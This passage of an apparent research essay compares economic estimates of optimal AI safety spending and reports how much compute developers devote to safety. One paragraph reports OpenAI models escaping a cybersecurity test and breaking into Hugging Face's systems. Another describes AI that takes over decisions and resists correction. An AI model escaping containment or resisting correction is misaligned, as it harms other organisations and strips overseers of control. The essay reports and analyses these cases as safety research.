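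The simulation results change just as much. Optimal spending is now zero in about 85 percent of the baseline runs, up from 33 percent, and the average optimum drops from 8.1 percent of GDP to about half a percent.

Even that average is more than a planner should spend. Each run finds the best spending for a planner who knows the true risk and effectiveness, but a real planner has to choose one amount before knowing either. The first dollar of safety spending returns roughly 50 cents on average across all the baseline ranges, so this planner would spend nothing. If the risk could be anywhere up to 10 percent, the same planner would spend a little over 4 percent of GDP a year.

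### Later versions and two discussants

The issue was already in a January 2025 draft, which has the same footnote and results. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the inputs, the rule of thumb with its factor of *T*, and the simulation results. In January 2026 he told Gilson that optimal spending was at least 1 percent of GDP (more than $310 billion a year) and slightly over 8 percent on average. None of these sources contains a correction.

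One of Jones's arguments avoids the error by spreading the total over several years. His $100,000 a person for removing a 1 percent risk comes to $5,000 a year over twenty years, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP per head. He was still using this calculation in the May 2026 slides for Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. However, it measures willingness to pay rather than optimal spending, and he notes in the slides that it ignores how effective the spending would be.

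Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was the paper's discussant at a meeting in July 2025. His slides, Lashkari (2023), *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, are misdated. He wrote the stopping condition in dollars, which makes total spending equal to the elasticity times $100,000. At an elasticity of 0.01, that is $1,000 a person, and he put two question marks over the step. Next to it he gave the baseline as 0.16 × $86,000, or about $14,000, which is spending for one year. He did not multiply it by ten, so he did not raise the mismatch.

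He objected to the inputs. Covid was plainly killing people and the cost of the response was clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less obvious what the money would buy. He suggested climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable and its disasters more concrete, yet by the estimate he cited the United States spends only 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigation and prevention. Jones's minimum of 1 percent would put AI safety on a par with climate policy and would also have matched the country's total investment in AI at the time.

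Lashkari also distrusted the expert surveys, because people are poor at judging small probabilities, their answers shift with the wording, and vivid scenarios come to mind too easily. He quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the survey's questions take an existential-risk perspective and ask how much to worry, when a careful risk analysis would be more useful. Survey errors matter more in the corrected version of Jones's model, where an error of a few percentage points in the risk can move the planner's spending between zero and 8 percent of GDP, than in the original, where spending is substantial whether the risk is 0.5 percent or 2 percent.

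Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. Lashkari raised the possibility of a planner who dislikes unknown odds and prepares for the worst credible probability. If that is 10 percent, such a planner would spend 15.8 percent of GDP even with the costs fully counted. But the worst case for effectiveness is that money achieves nothing, and a planner who prepared for that would spend nothing.

A harder problem is whether safety spending can be separated from AI development at all. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI is developed. The economist Joshua Gans went further in *i think we will be ok*, a blog post about the conference where Jones presented the paper. He wrote that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the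 main sacrifice for safety is getting AI's benefits later, which Jones's model leaves out. Gan's race model, by contrast, treats delay as the main safety measure and puts a price on each month of it.

### Is extinction worth the sum of its deaths?

Jones values extinction as 340 million separate American deaths. Governments set the $10 million figure for car crashes and pollution, where the rest of society carries on. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, the published comment on Jones's paper, looks at what the United States pays to avoid extinction from an asteroid collision.

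Judith Chevalier, also an economist, estimates that the annual chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million. NASA spent under $2 billion on planetary defense from 2015 to 2024, including a 2022 mission that pushed an asteroid off its path. She guesses that this work halved the danger. Over ten years, that would reduce each person's risk of death by 1.2 in 100,000, preventing about 4,000 expected deaths among 340 million people. At a generous total cost of $3 billion, the country paid about $750,000 per death prevented. The corresponding figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million.

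Chevalier's value per life is probably too low. Nearly half of the 2.4-in-a-million risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but she counts them as if they would kill the entire population. Leaving them out raises her value to about $1.2 million a life, still far below Jones's. If a planner used Chevalier's value, Jones's original equation would give zero spending at baseline, even with the units unchanged.

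People may care about extinction even when their governments spend little to prevent it. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of Americans thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defense. Voters may misjudge tiny probabilities, and the risk from AI is harder for them to judge than the risk from asteroids because astronomers can calculate an orbit. Countries may also be free-riding on each other, because preventing extinction protects even those that pay nothing. By contrast, people who stay at home in a pandemic mostly protect themselves. The asteroid budget may also fall short of the social optimum, so it is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should pay. Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk.

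### What would $100 billion have to achieve?

In more recent talks, Jones gives a smaller figure, saying it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion a year. At $10 million per life, a year of this spending pays for itself if it prevents 10,000 expected deaths. Among 340 million Americans, that means lowering each person's risk of death by about 0.003 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, that is a reduction of about 1/340.

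On the baseline curve, the first $100 billion of safety spending would cost more than its benefits are worth. If $31 trillion removes half of the removable risk, the first $100 billion removes about one part in 900 of the total risk. That would prevent 3,800 expected deaths, a benefit worth $38 billion. To break even, safety work would have to be about 2.6 times as effective as Jones assumes, or the risk 2.6 times as high.

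The curve may well understate the benefit of early spending. It is almost straight at the start, so the first billion dollars achieves hardly more than the hundredth billion. If a few cheap measures, perhaps including a basic test for dangerous abilities, provide much of the benefit, the first $100 billion could be worth several times its cost while the next trillion is wasted. We can infer very little about budgets on that scale from Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk.

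The result also changes if the planner counts people outside the United States. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and American safety work that lowered the risk would protect all of them. On the same baseline curve, spending $100 billion would prevent about 90,000 expected deaths worldwide, so it would break even if the average life were worth $1.1 million.

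## Do other calculations of the optimum agree?

In Jones's model, optimal safety spending is zero when the risk of extinction is 1 percent and every year's cost is counted. Other economists get much larger figures from similar risks, up to a quarter of all consumption every year. Part of the disagreement arises because some figures are upper limits on spending and others are budgets. Much of the rest comes from different guesses about how well safety spending works.

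### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a planner would accept in exchange for the growth advanced AI could bring, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk.

Their model of the future branches at four points. First, AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task may arrive. Second, that AI may take over the main decisions from humans. Third, if it does, its goals may be misaligned with human welfare, which leads to extinction. Fourth, if its goals are good at first, it may still be non-corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when those goals later turn out to be wrong, and extinction follows after a delay. With a 50 percent chance at each branch, the overall chance of extinction is about 19 percent.

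Without a takeover, consumption grows 1.75 percent a year. In the main case, an AI that takes over raises growth to 30 percent, and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The result depends on risk aversion, θ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Above 1, satisfaction has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth adds little to a comfortable life.

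| θ | Highest immediate extinction risk accepted | Same, if a year of life is worth 4.5 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1 and conclude that the planner would reject AI in nearly every scenario unless it were almost completely safe. The last column, a new calculation, weakens that conclusion. Their formula measures consumption in multiples of subsistence, and their results match it only if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At θ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Valuing a life with 40 years left at $10 million implies that each year is worth about 4.5 years of consumption.

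### The price of certainty

To find willingness to pay, Growiec and Prettner assume that the takeover happens and ask what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to be certain that the AI is and stays aligned. They set θ at 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything. For an immediate extinction risk *p*, their formula then reduces to

share given up = 1 − *e*^(−*p* × (ln *C* + *g*/ρ))

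Here *C* is today's consumption in multiples of subsistence, *g* is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. In the main case, ln *C* is about 10.8 and *g*/ρ is 10, so nearly half of the exponent comes from future growth. Avoiding a 10 percent risk is worth 87.5 percent of consumption.

In the best-known result, the planner faces a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction plus a 1 percent chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up 25 percent of consumption in the main case and at least 12 percent at every growth and discount rate tested. Growiec and Prettner round the 12 percent down to "at least 10%" and say that this holds even for computer scientist Yann LeCun's very low risk estimate.

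That comparison doesn't work because their two 1 percent risks apply only after a takeover, which has a 0.5 percent chance in their own illustration of LeCun's view. A planner with that view, paying before knowing whether a takeover will happen, would give up about 0.14 percent of consumption, which is still about $27 billion a year for the United States.

All these figures are upper limits on optimal spending. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, call willingness to pay society's reservation price, and note that the decision to act also depends on the cost. Growiec and Prettner's model has no link between spending and risk, so it cannot produce an optimum. A planner who would pay 25 percent of consumption to eliminate the risk should spend nothing if money doesn't reduce it, and very little if a cheap fix removes it. Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment "colossal".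 They may be right, but the claim needs an estimate of how much spending would reduce the risk.

### A programme that passes the ordinary test

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make such an estimate. They cost a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters at under $400 billion. In their judgment it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. They value the benefit in four steps:

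- At least five of every nine people die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

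About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme therefore passes a cost-benefit test without counting future generations. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are 20 times the cost.

The result applies more to pandemics than to AI, because biosecurity takes about $300 billion of the $320 billion that they itemise, while AI safety and governance take up to $10 billion. On their cautious figures, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over a century, or about 1 percent a decade, so the money would have to remove about 1/680 of the risk for a decade.

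On Jones's baseline curve, $10 billion removes only about one part in 9,000, so the AI programme falls far short of that target, which seems an easy one. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1-point figure by imagining 1,000 worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell and asking whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is a reasonable way to explain a guess, but it isn't evidence for it.

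### Counting future people

Shulman and Thornley avoid the argument from future generations because it implies policies that voters would not accept. If losing all future lives outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk.

Growiec and Prettner's discount rates show how much the weight of the future matters. For the two 1 percent risks, with 30 percent growth, the planner's ceiling changes as follows:

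| Discount rate | Share of consumption given up each year |
|---|---|
| 5% | 18% |
| 3% | 25% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 0.2% | 96% |

A planner who adds up everyone's welfare, instead of averaging it, subtracts population growth from the discount rate and so gives up more for safety. But future people would also benefit from the economic growth that AI brings. At θ = 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the immediate extinction risk that the planner accepts from 45 to 69 percent. Giving more weight to the future can therefore make a planner willing both to spend more on safety and to accept more risk from AI.

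Actual budgets should respond less than these ceilings do, because safety measures overlap. In Shulman and Thornley's example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. One measure would halve the first chance and another would halve the second. Whichever comes first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point. They expect ordinary cost-benefit analysis to fund the best measures already, so that concern for future people adds only weaker ones. But how much it adds depends on where spending starts. In the corrected version of Jones's model, counting one future generation raises the optimum from zero to 4.9 percent of GDP.

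### Several catastrophes at once

Avoiding dangers other than AI could also be worth large sacrifices. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2019) finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption. Adding the separate values of avoiding nuclear war and climate change could bring the total above 100 percent of consumption.

Martin and Pindyck's earlier paper shows why valuing catastrophes separately is misleading. Suppose two catastrophes will each halve future consumption, and preventing either one costs 35 percent of present and future consumption. With θ at 2, society would pay up to 40 percent to prevent either one, so each seems worth preventing. But it would pay only 60 percent to prevent both, because losing another dollar hurts people more when they have already given up a third of their consumption. The best choice is to prevent only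 one of the two.

Small projects can also crowd each other out if there are enough of them. If preventing each of many catastrophes costs 1.5 percent of consumption and is worth 2 percent, a society should prevent about 17 of them at θ = 2 and about six at θ = 4. The problem disappears at θ = 1, where Martin and Pindyck find that the usual rule of judging each project separately works. Crowding out hardly matters for a single programme that costs a fraction of a percent of GDP, but it matters a great deal for estimates that put willingness to pay at 25 percent for AI alone.

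### A ceiling from computer security

Companies face a smaller version of the planner's problem when they decide how much to spend on protecting their data. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model of that choice in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the model's main result, that for two broad classes of curve relating security spending to the chance of a breach, the best budget never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss.

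The result is easy to derive when risk falls exponentially, so that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of what remains. Let *L* be the expected loss that spending could prevent, and *a* the effectiveness of spending. After spending *z*, the planner's total cost is

*z* + *L* × *e*^(−*az*)

The cost is lowest where another dollar prevents exactly a dollar of loss, so *aL* × *e*^(−*az*) = 1. Solving for *z* gives the best budget:

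*z* = ln(*aL*) / *a*

The product *aL* is the loss that the first dollar prevents. If it is less than 1, the planner spends nothing. Otherwise the budget as a share of *L* is ln(*aL*)/(*aL*), which peaks at 1/*e*, or 37 percent, when *aL* equals *e* (about 2.72).

Take a 1 percent risk over ten years that every American dies. At $10 million a life, the expected loss for 340 million people is $34 trillion. If half the risk is removable, *L* is $17 trillion, and the ceiling is $6.3 trillion, or about 2 percent of GDP a year. The best budget within that ceiling depends on effectiveness:

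| Cost of halving the removable risk | Loss prevented by the first dollar | Best ten-year budget | Share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $236 | $0.4 trillion | 0.1% |
| $500 billion | $24 | $2.3 trillion | 0.7% |
| $5 trillion | $2.36 | $6.2 trillion | 2.0% |
| $31 trillion | $0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The optimal safety budget is largest when safety is expensive but still worth buying. A small optimal budget can mean either that safety work is very effective or that it is nearly useless.

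The ceiling fails for some other curves. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and still justify spending up to half the expected loss. In the cases that justify about half, the last dollar of the best budget still prevents about half as much loss as the first. After he relaxed one technical condition, the best budget could come close to the whole loss. This happens when risk falls in nearly a straight line until a fixed sum removes almost all of it, so the last dollars are nearly as useful as the first. The ceiling can also fail if early spending achieves little until it passes a threshold. AI safety might be like that, because Growiec and Prettner argue that alignment has to work on the first critical try, in which case a half-finished solution might be worth very little.

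*L* must also include everyone's losses, so an extension of the model described in *Investing in Cybersecurity* adds outsiders' losses to the firm's before applying the 37 percent limit. In the first section's example, the developer's budget is 30 percent of its own expected loss, close to the limit for a private firm, while the planner's larger budget is only 0.9 percent of the public's expected loss.

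### The size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending

If halving the removable risk costs $500 billion, the best ten-year budget is $3.9 trillion at a 10 percent risk, $2.3 trillion at 1 percent, $0.6 trillion at 0.1 percent and nothing at 0.01 percent. The estimates of the probability of doom that Growiec and Prettner collect run from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent, which covers this whole range of risks. The estimates also refer to different periods and often come without a stated assumption about how much safety work is done.

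The effectiveness of safety work is even less certain. Jones assumes a value, Shulman and Thornley rely on judgment, and Growiec and Prettner leave it out. Maryland Smith Research (2026), writing about the Gordon-Loeb model, notes that companies can update their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of security as they get new information. Companies suffer attacks often enough to learn from them. Nobody has a comparable record for extinction, so estimates of how much safety work reduces that risk have to come from smaller failures, experiments and expert judgment.

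## What share of a developer's resources should go to safety?

A developer has to divide its money, staff and chips between safety and everything else, so proposals aimed at companies usually specify a share instead of a sum. The best-known proposals are a third of the R&D budget and a quarter of all compute, and both figures are judgements. Gan has since modelled how a developer should divide its compute, but the right share in that model depends on a limit on how much service customers should give up for safety, which Gan sets by hand.

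### A third of the R&D budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They argue that AI may soon pose extreme risks, while only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. In their view, more computing power alone won't solve the safety problems, but more research may bring progress because few people have worked on them. They add that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

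This argument supports spending more, but it doesn't show that the share should be a third. To derive that figure, Bengio and colleagues would have to estimate how much another dollar would reduce the risk, and they admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. They call a third comparable to spending on capabilities, but a company that put the other two-thirds into capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety. According to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

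In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, Chinese and Western scientists also jointly call on leading developers to devote at least a third of their R&D to safety. They ask governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Hinton again suggested "like a third" in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, but he meant a third of computing power rather than of R&D.

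The imaginary developer in the first section spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $5 billion on R&D compute. To spend a third of that budget, or $2 billion, on safety, it would have to give safety 20 percent of its R&D compute even if every researcher worked on safety.

### A quarter of all compute

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes legally requiring American developers to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25 percent on published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. Safety would then take at least five-sixths of R&D compute, so the proposal is far more demanding than Bengio and colleagues' third.

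The group offers both percentages as examples. It used its forecasting model to estimate how the split would affect the pace of progress, but not to choose the split. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, which it considers low enough to be acceptable even if companies secretly spent all of that share on capabilities. It would raise the minimum once the rules worked. It also suggests a pilot now, with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

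Auditors would need about the same access as employees. They would check that the compute a company says it uses for customers really serves outside customers, and that the company doesn't train its models on the results. Safety compute is harder to check, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on it, with limited exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay the full cost of research that its rivals could also use. But researchers may avoid testing the company's most advanced methods if they have to publish them.

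Some of this access already exists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun working with embedded outside evaluators. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes moving compute and staff away from automated AI research if that research crosses certain danger thresholds. The report gives no percentage and leaves open how best to divide resources between safety, customers and other uses.

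### Three uses for the same chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, replaces the earlier model's three racing labs with one developer and a regulator. The scenario is otherwise the same, with an 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk. At full speed, the developer puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Safety research includes alignment, testing and work to understand what happens inside models, as Gan explains in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

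The stock of safety knowledge again lowers every later hazard. If safety's share of compute is *s*, the stock grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)]

and each unit of knowledge divides the hazard by about 2.7. The first ½ in the brackets stands for learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from models already in use.

Gan then lets the regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would have had during the takeoff. The value of service grows with the square root of compute, so customers' share can fall from 45 to 35.2 percent while safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Nearly three times the compute makes safety learning only 36 percent faster, but that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent, or to 51 percent with the best timing.

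The 14.8 percent is not an optimum, because it follows from the 11.5 percent limit that Gan chose:

| Service customers give up during the takeoff | Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 31% |

The last step in the table lowers the risk by nearly 10 percentage points. Because services grow so fast, customers lose only 1.1 percent of what they would otherwise receive over five years. A social planner would accept that trade even if a catastrophe destroyed nothing except five years of AI services. With these inputs, the planner's safety share would be far above 15 percent.

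### Should customers or capability research pay?

A developer learns the same amount from a chip moved to safety whether the chip comes from serving customers or from capability research. Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive, while taking one percentage point of compute from research delays the end of the takeoff by about three days. That delay allows more time for learning but also lengthens exposure to the hazard. The learning effect is larger, so compute taken from research lowers the hazard 25 percent more than compute taken from customers.

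The delay also harms customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff. If customers can use all those chips, their share of compute jumps to 95 percent then, so waiting harms them a lot and the regulator should take the compute for safety from them. If they can't use any, waiting harms them little and research should give up compute as well. The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff.

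With the 11.5 percent limit, letting the regulator cut research as well as customer service lowers the risk under Gan's best plan by at most 0.9 percentage points. Being able to cut research matters more when customers have already given up many chips, because losing each further chip then hurts them more.

The answer also depends on how much compute initially goes to research. If the share is above 64 percent, extra safety compute should come from research, no matter how many chips customers can use later. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to purposes other than serving paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

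### The published targets in Gan's model

The last three rows below are new calculations using Gan's equations. They assume that customers can use all the chips that research frees up at the end. In the last row, a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities, as the AI Futures Project assumes.

| Rule | Research / safety / customers | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Service lost over five years |
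|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 / 5 / 45 | 18 months | 75% | 0 |
| Gan's constant share | 50 / 14.8 / 35.2 | 18 months | 58% | 0.4% |
| A third of R&D compute, taken from customers | 50 / 25 / 25 | 18 months | 46% | 0.8% |
| A third of R&D compute, taken from research | 36.7 / 18.3 / 45 | 20 months | 47% | 1.1% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5 / 25 / 70 | 28 months | 19% | 6% |

The AI Futures Project's split reduces risk the most because it gives safety research both more compute and more time. Slowing capabilities research to the same pace but leaving safety at 5 percent of compute would put the risk at 52 percent. Raising safety to 25 percent without slowing capabilities research would put it at 46 percent. Doing both lowers it to 19 percent, because the safety knowledge available at each stage is the speed of learning multiplied by the months spent learning.

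That 19 percent is probably too optimistic. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, expects a risk of around 40 percent under its preferred policy, in which outside assessors cap each company's monthly risk, and it considers fixed compute shares a worse policy. Gan's equations therefore seem to give safety research a larger effect on risk than the AI Futures Project expects.

### Early or late?

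Gan's best plan starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and lowers the share step by step to 5 percent. A simpler plan gives safety 26 percent of compute until capability has covered 30 percent of the distance to the end of the takeoff, and 5 percent after that. Its risk is 52 percent, compared with 58 percent for the constant share, even though it gives safety slightly less compute in total. Because progress speeds up, the early phase lasts until month 12 of 18, by Gan's formula for arrival dates.

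In the model, devoting compute to safety early is worthwhile because what the developer learns at the start reduces risk from then on. Customers also lose less, since the developer has fewer chips then and its AI models are less useful. Learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips, so the developer learns as much from giving safety 5 percent in the first month as in the last, when 5 percent is eight times as many chips.

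Others expect safety work to become more productive as models improve. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models. This is a reason not to spend heavily years before the takeoff, but Gan starts counting only when AI can already automate software engineering. The AI Futures Project disagrees with Gan more directly. It cares most about slowing down late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

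Gan calculates that the case for early spending would reverse only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff, and if that rise also outpaced the growing value of customer service and the decline in the remaining danger. Gan's baseline assumes that AI makes capability research ten times as fast but safety research no more productive. That seems lopsided, since AI that speeds up one should speed up the other at least somewhat. If it did, and if safety learning also grew with the number of chips, the best share of resources for safety might start low and rise.

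### What the inputs decide

The AI Futures Project offered the scenario's numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan sets the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent. The forecasters gave the 40 percent figure for their risk caps, and Gan chose to apply it to a pause. The best customer-funded plan would leave a risk of 43 percent if the pause lowered the risk to 30 percent instead, and 58 percent if the pause lowered it only to 50 percent.

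The starting risk matters less for the choice of shares. The same plan reduces a 25 percent risk to 14 percent and a 5 percent risk to 2.6 percent. It removes roughly half the risk in both cases because Gan scales the effect of the pause along with the starting risk.

The share of learning that needs no dedicated compute matters a great deal. The next table, also a new calculation, keeps safety at a constant 14.8 percent of compute:

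| Learning at the 5% share that needs no dedicated compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Half (Gan's baseline) | 58% |
| Three-quarters | 66% |
| Nine-tenths | 72% |

If researchers learn most of what they need from models already in use, tripling the compute for safety research achieves almost nothing. Delay works better because it allows more time for all kinds of learning. Gan finds that when nine-tenths of learning comes from models in use, any extra safety compute should come from capability research. Estimates of this fraction would therefore help to decide whether a safety share is worth enforcing.

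The model also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff. If the hazard at the end of the takeoff instead persists and fades only as knowledge grows, the chance of catastrophe is above 99 percent both at full speed and with about 14.5 percent of compute devoted to safety.

A regulator who has to fix the shares before learning how safety research works also doesn't know whether that research will speed up capabilities. Gan compares 13 possibilities. If safety research doesn't speed up capabilities, a share fixed in advance under the 11.5 percent limit comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant share. If it does, the fixed share can fall 5.9 points short, because customers get better models sooner and the regulator could have moved more of their compute to safety without exceeding the limit.

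## How much computing power and money do developers spend on safety?

Anthropic says it spent about 6 percent of its R&D compute on safety research in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. That comes to about $30 million for the week, or roughly $1.5 billion a year, at the rate it was then paying for computing power. OpenAI has published two figures of 20 percent. One was a promise to a safety team in 2023, which people who knew the team's work say OpenAI never kept. The other is the cost of monitoring its own models, not a share of its research.

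### What Anthropic counted

The 6 percent figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, which also measures the share of the company's research that AI carries out. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". A company can log which job ran on which chips, but it is harder to track how researchers divide their time.

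Someone still has to decide which logged jobs count as safety research. Anthropic excluded work that improves both capability and safety, IT之家 reports. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of a model. Both choices lower the figure, which the company calls conservative.

Counting mixed work as safety work could raise a developer's safety share a lot. The imaginary developer in the first section used 10 percent of its R&D compute for human-feedback training, which is mixed work. If Anthropic used the same share for mixed work and counted all of it, its safety share would be 16 percent instead of 6.

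Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news reports disagree about what it means. According to IT之家, safety used about 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven R&D, the part of the research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven R&D used 12 percent of all R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation. If IT之家 is right, safety's share is twice as large in AI-driven R&D as in Anthropic's research overall. The 12 percent would still cover only part of the company's R&D, so it can't replace the overall figure of 6 percent.

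Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals, so six percent may seem low. Anthropic explains the figure by saying that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model.

Final training runs can't account for much of the difference, however. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final runs that produced its released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. If Anthropic's R&D compute divides up the same way, leaving out the final runs raises safety's share only from 6 percent to 6.7 percent. Capability experiments must therefore also use far more compute than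 safety experiments do. That is plausible, since developers test ideas at increasing scale before they commit to a final run.

The explanation may also be getting weaker. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A company whose AI can lead research projects can use more computing power for safety research without first hiring more researchers.

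### Why one week proves little

Safety's share of R&D compute can change while the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of R&D compute, 6 of them for safety. If a large training run ends and 30 units go back to serving customers, safety's share rises to 8.6 percent. If a new run adds 50 units instead, the share falls to 4 percent.

Something similar probably happened at OpenAI in August 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then halted many research jobs until they met stricter security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it was moving safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first. Safety's share of the compute in use may well have been unusually high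 that month, even if safety researchers had less compute than before.

Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and expects the numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down. Comparing companies would require common definitions and independent checks, so Anthropic wants its embedded outside evaluators to monitor the figures too. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every company log all its jobs in chip-hours so that auditors could check how it divides its compute.

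### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, in May 2024.

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the safety team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more chips between budgets. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

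The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. In 2026 the New Yorker put the share of compute that the team received at 1 to 2 percent. That would fall short of the first two interpretations but fit the third. The team lasted less than a year, so nobody can check whether OpenAI would have provided most of the compute in the fourth.

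Even in the most generous version of its pledge, OpenAI promised safety a shrinking share of its compute, because the 20 percent applied to the compute it had secured by July 2023 and its total was growing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. If its total compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two.

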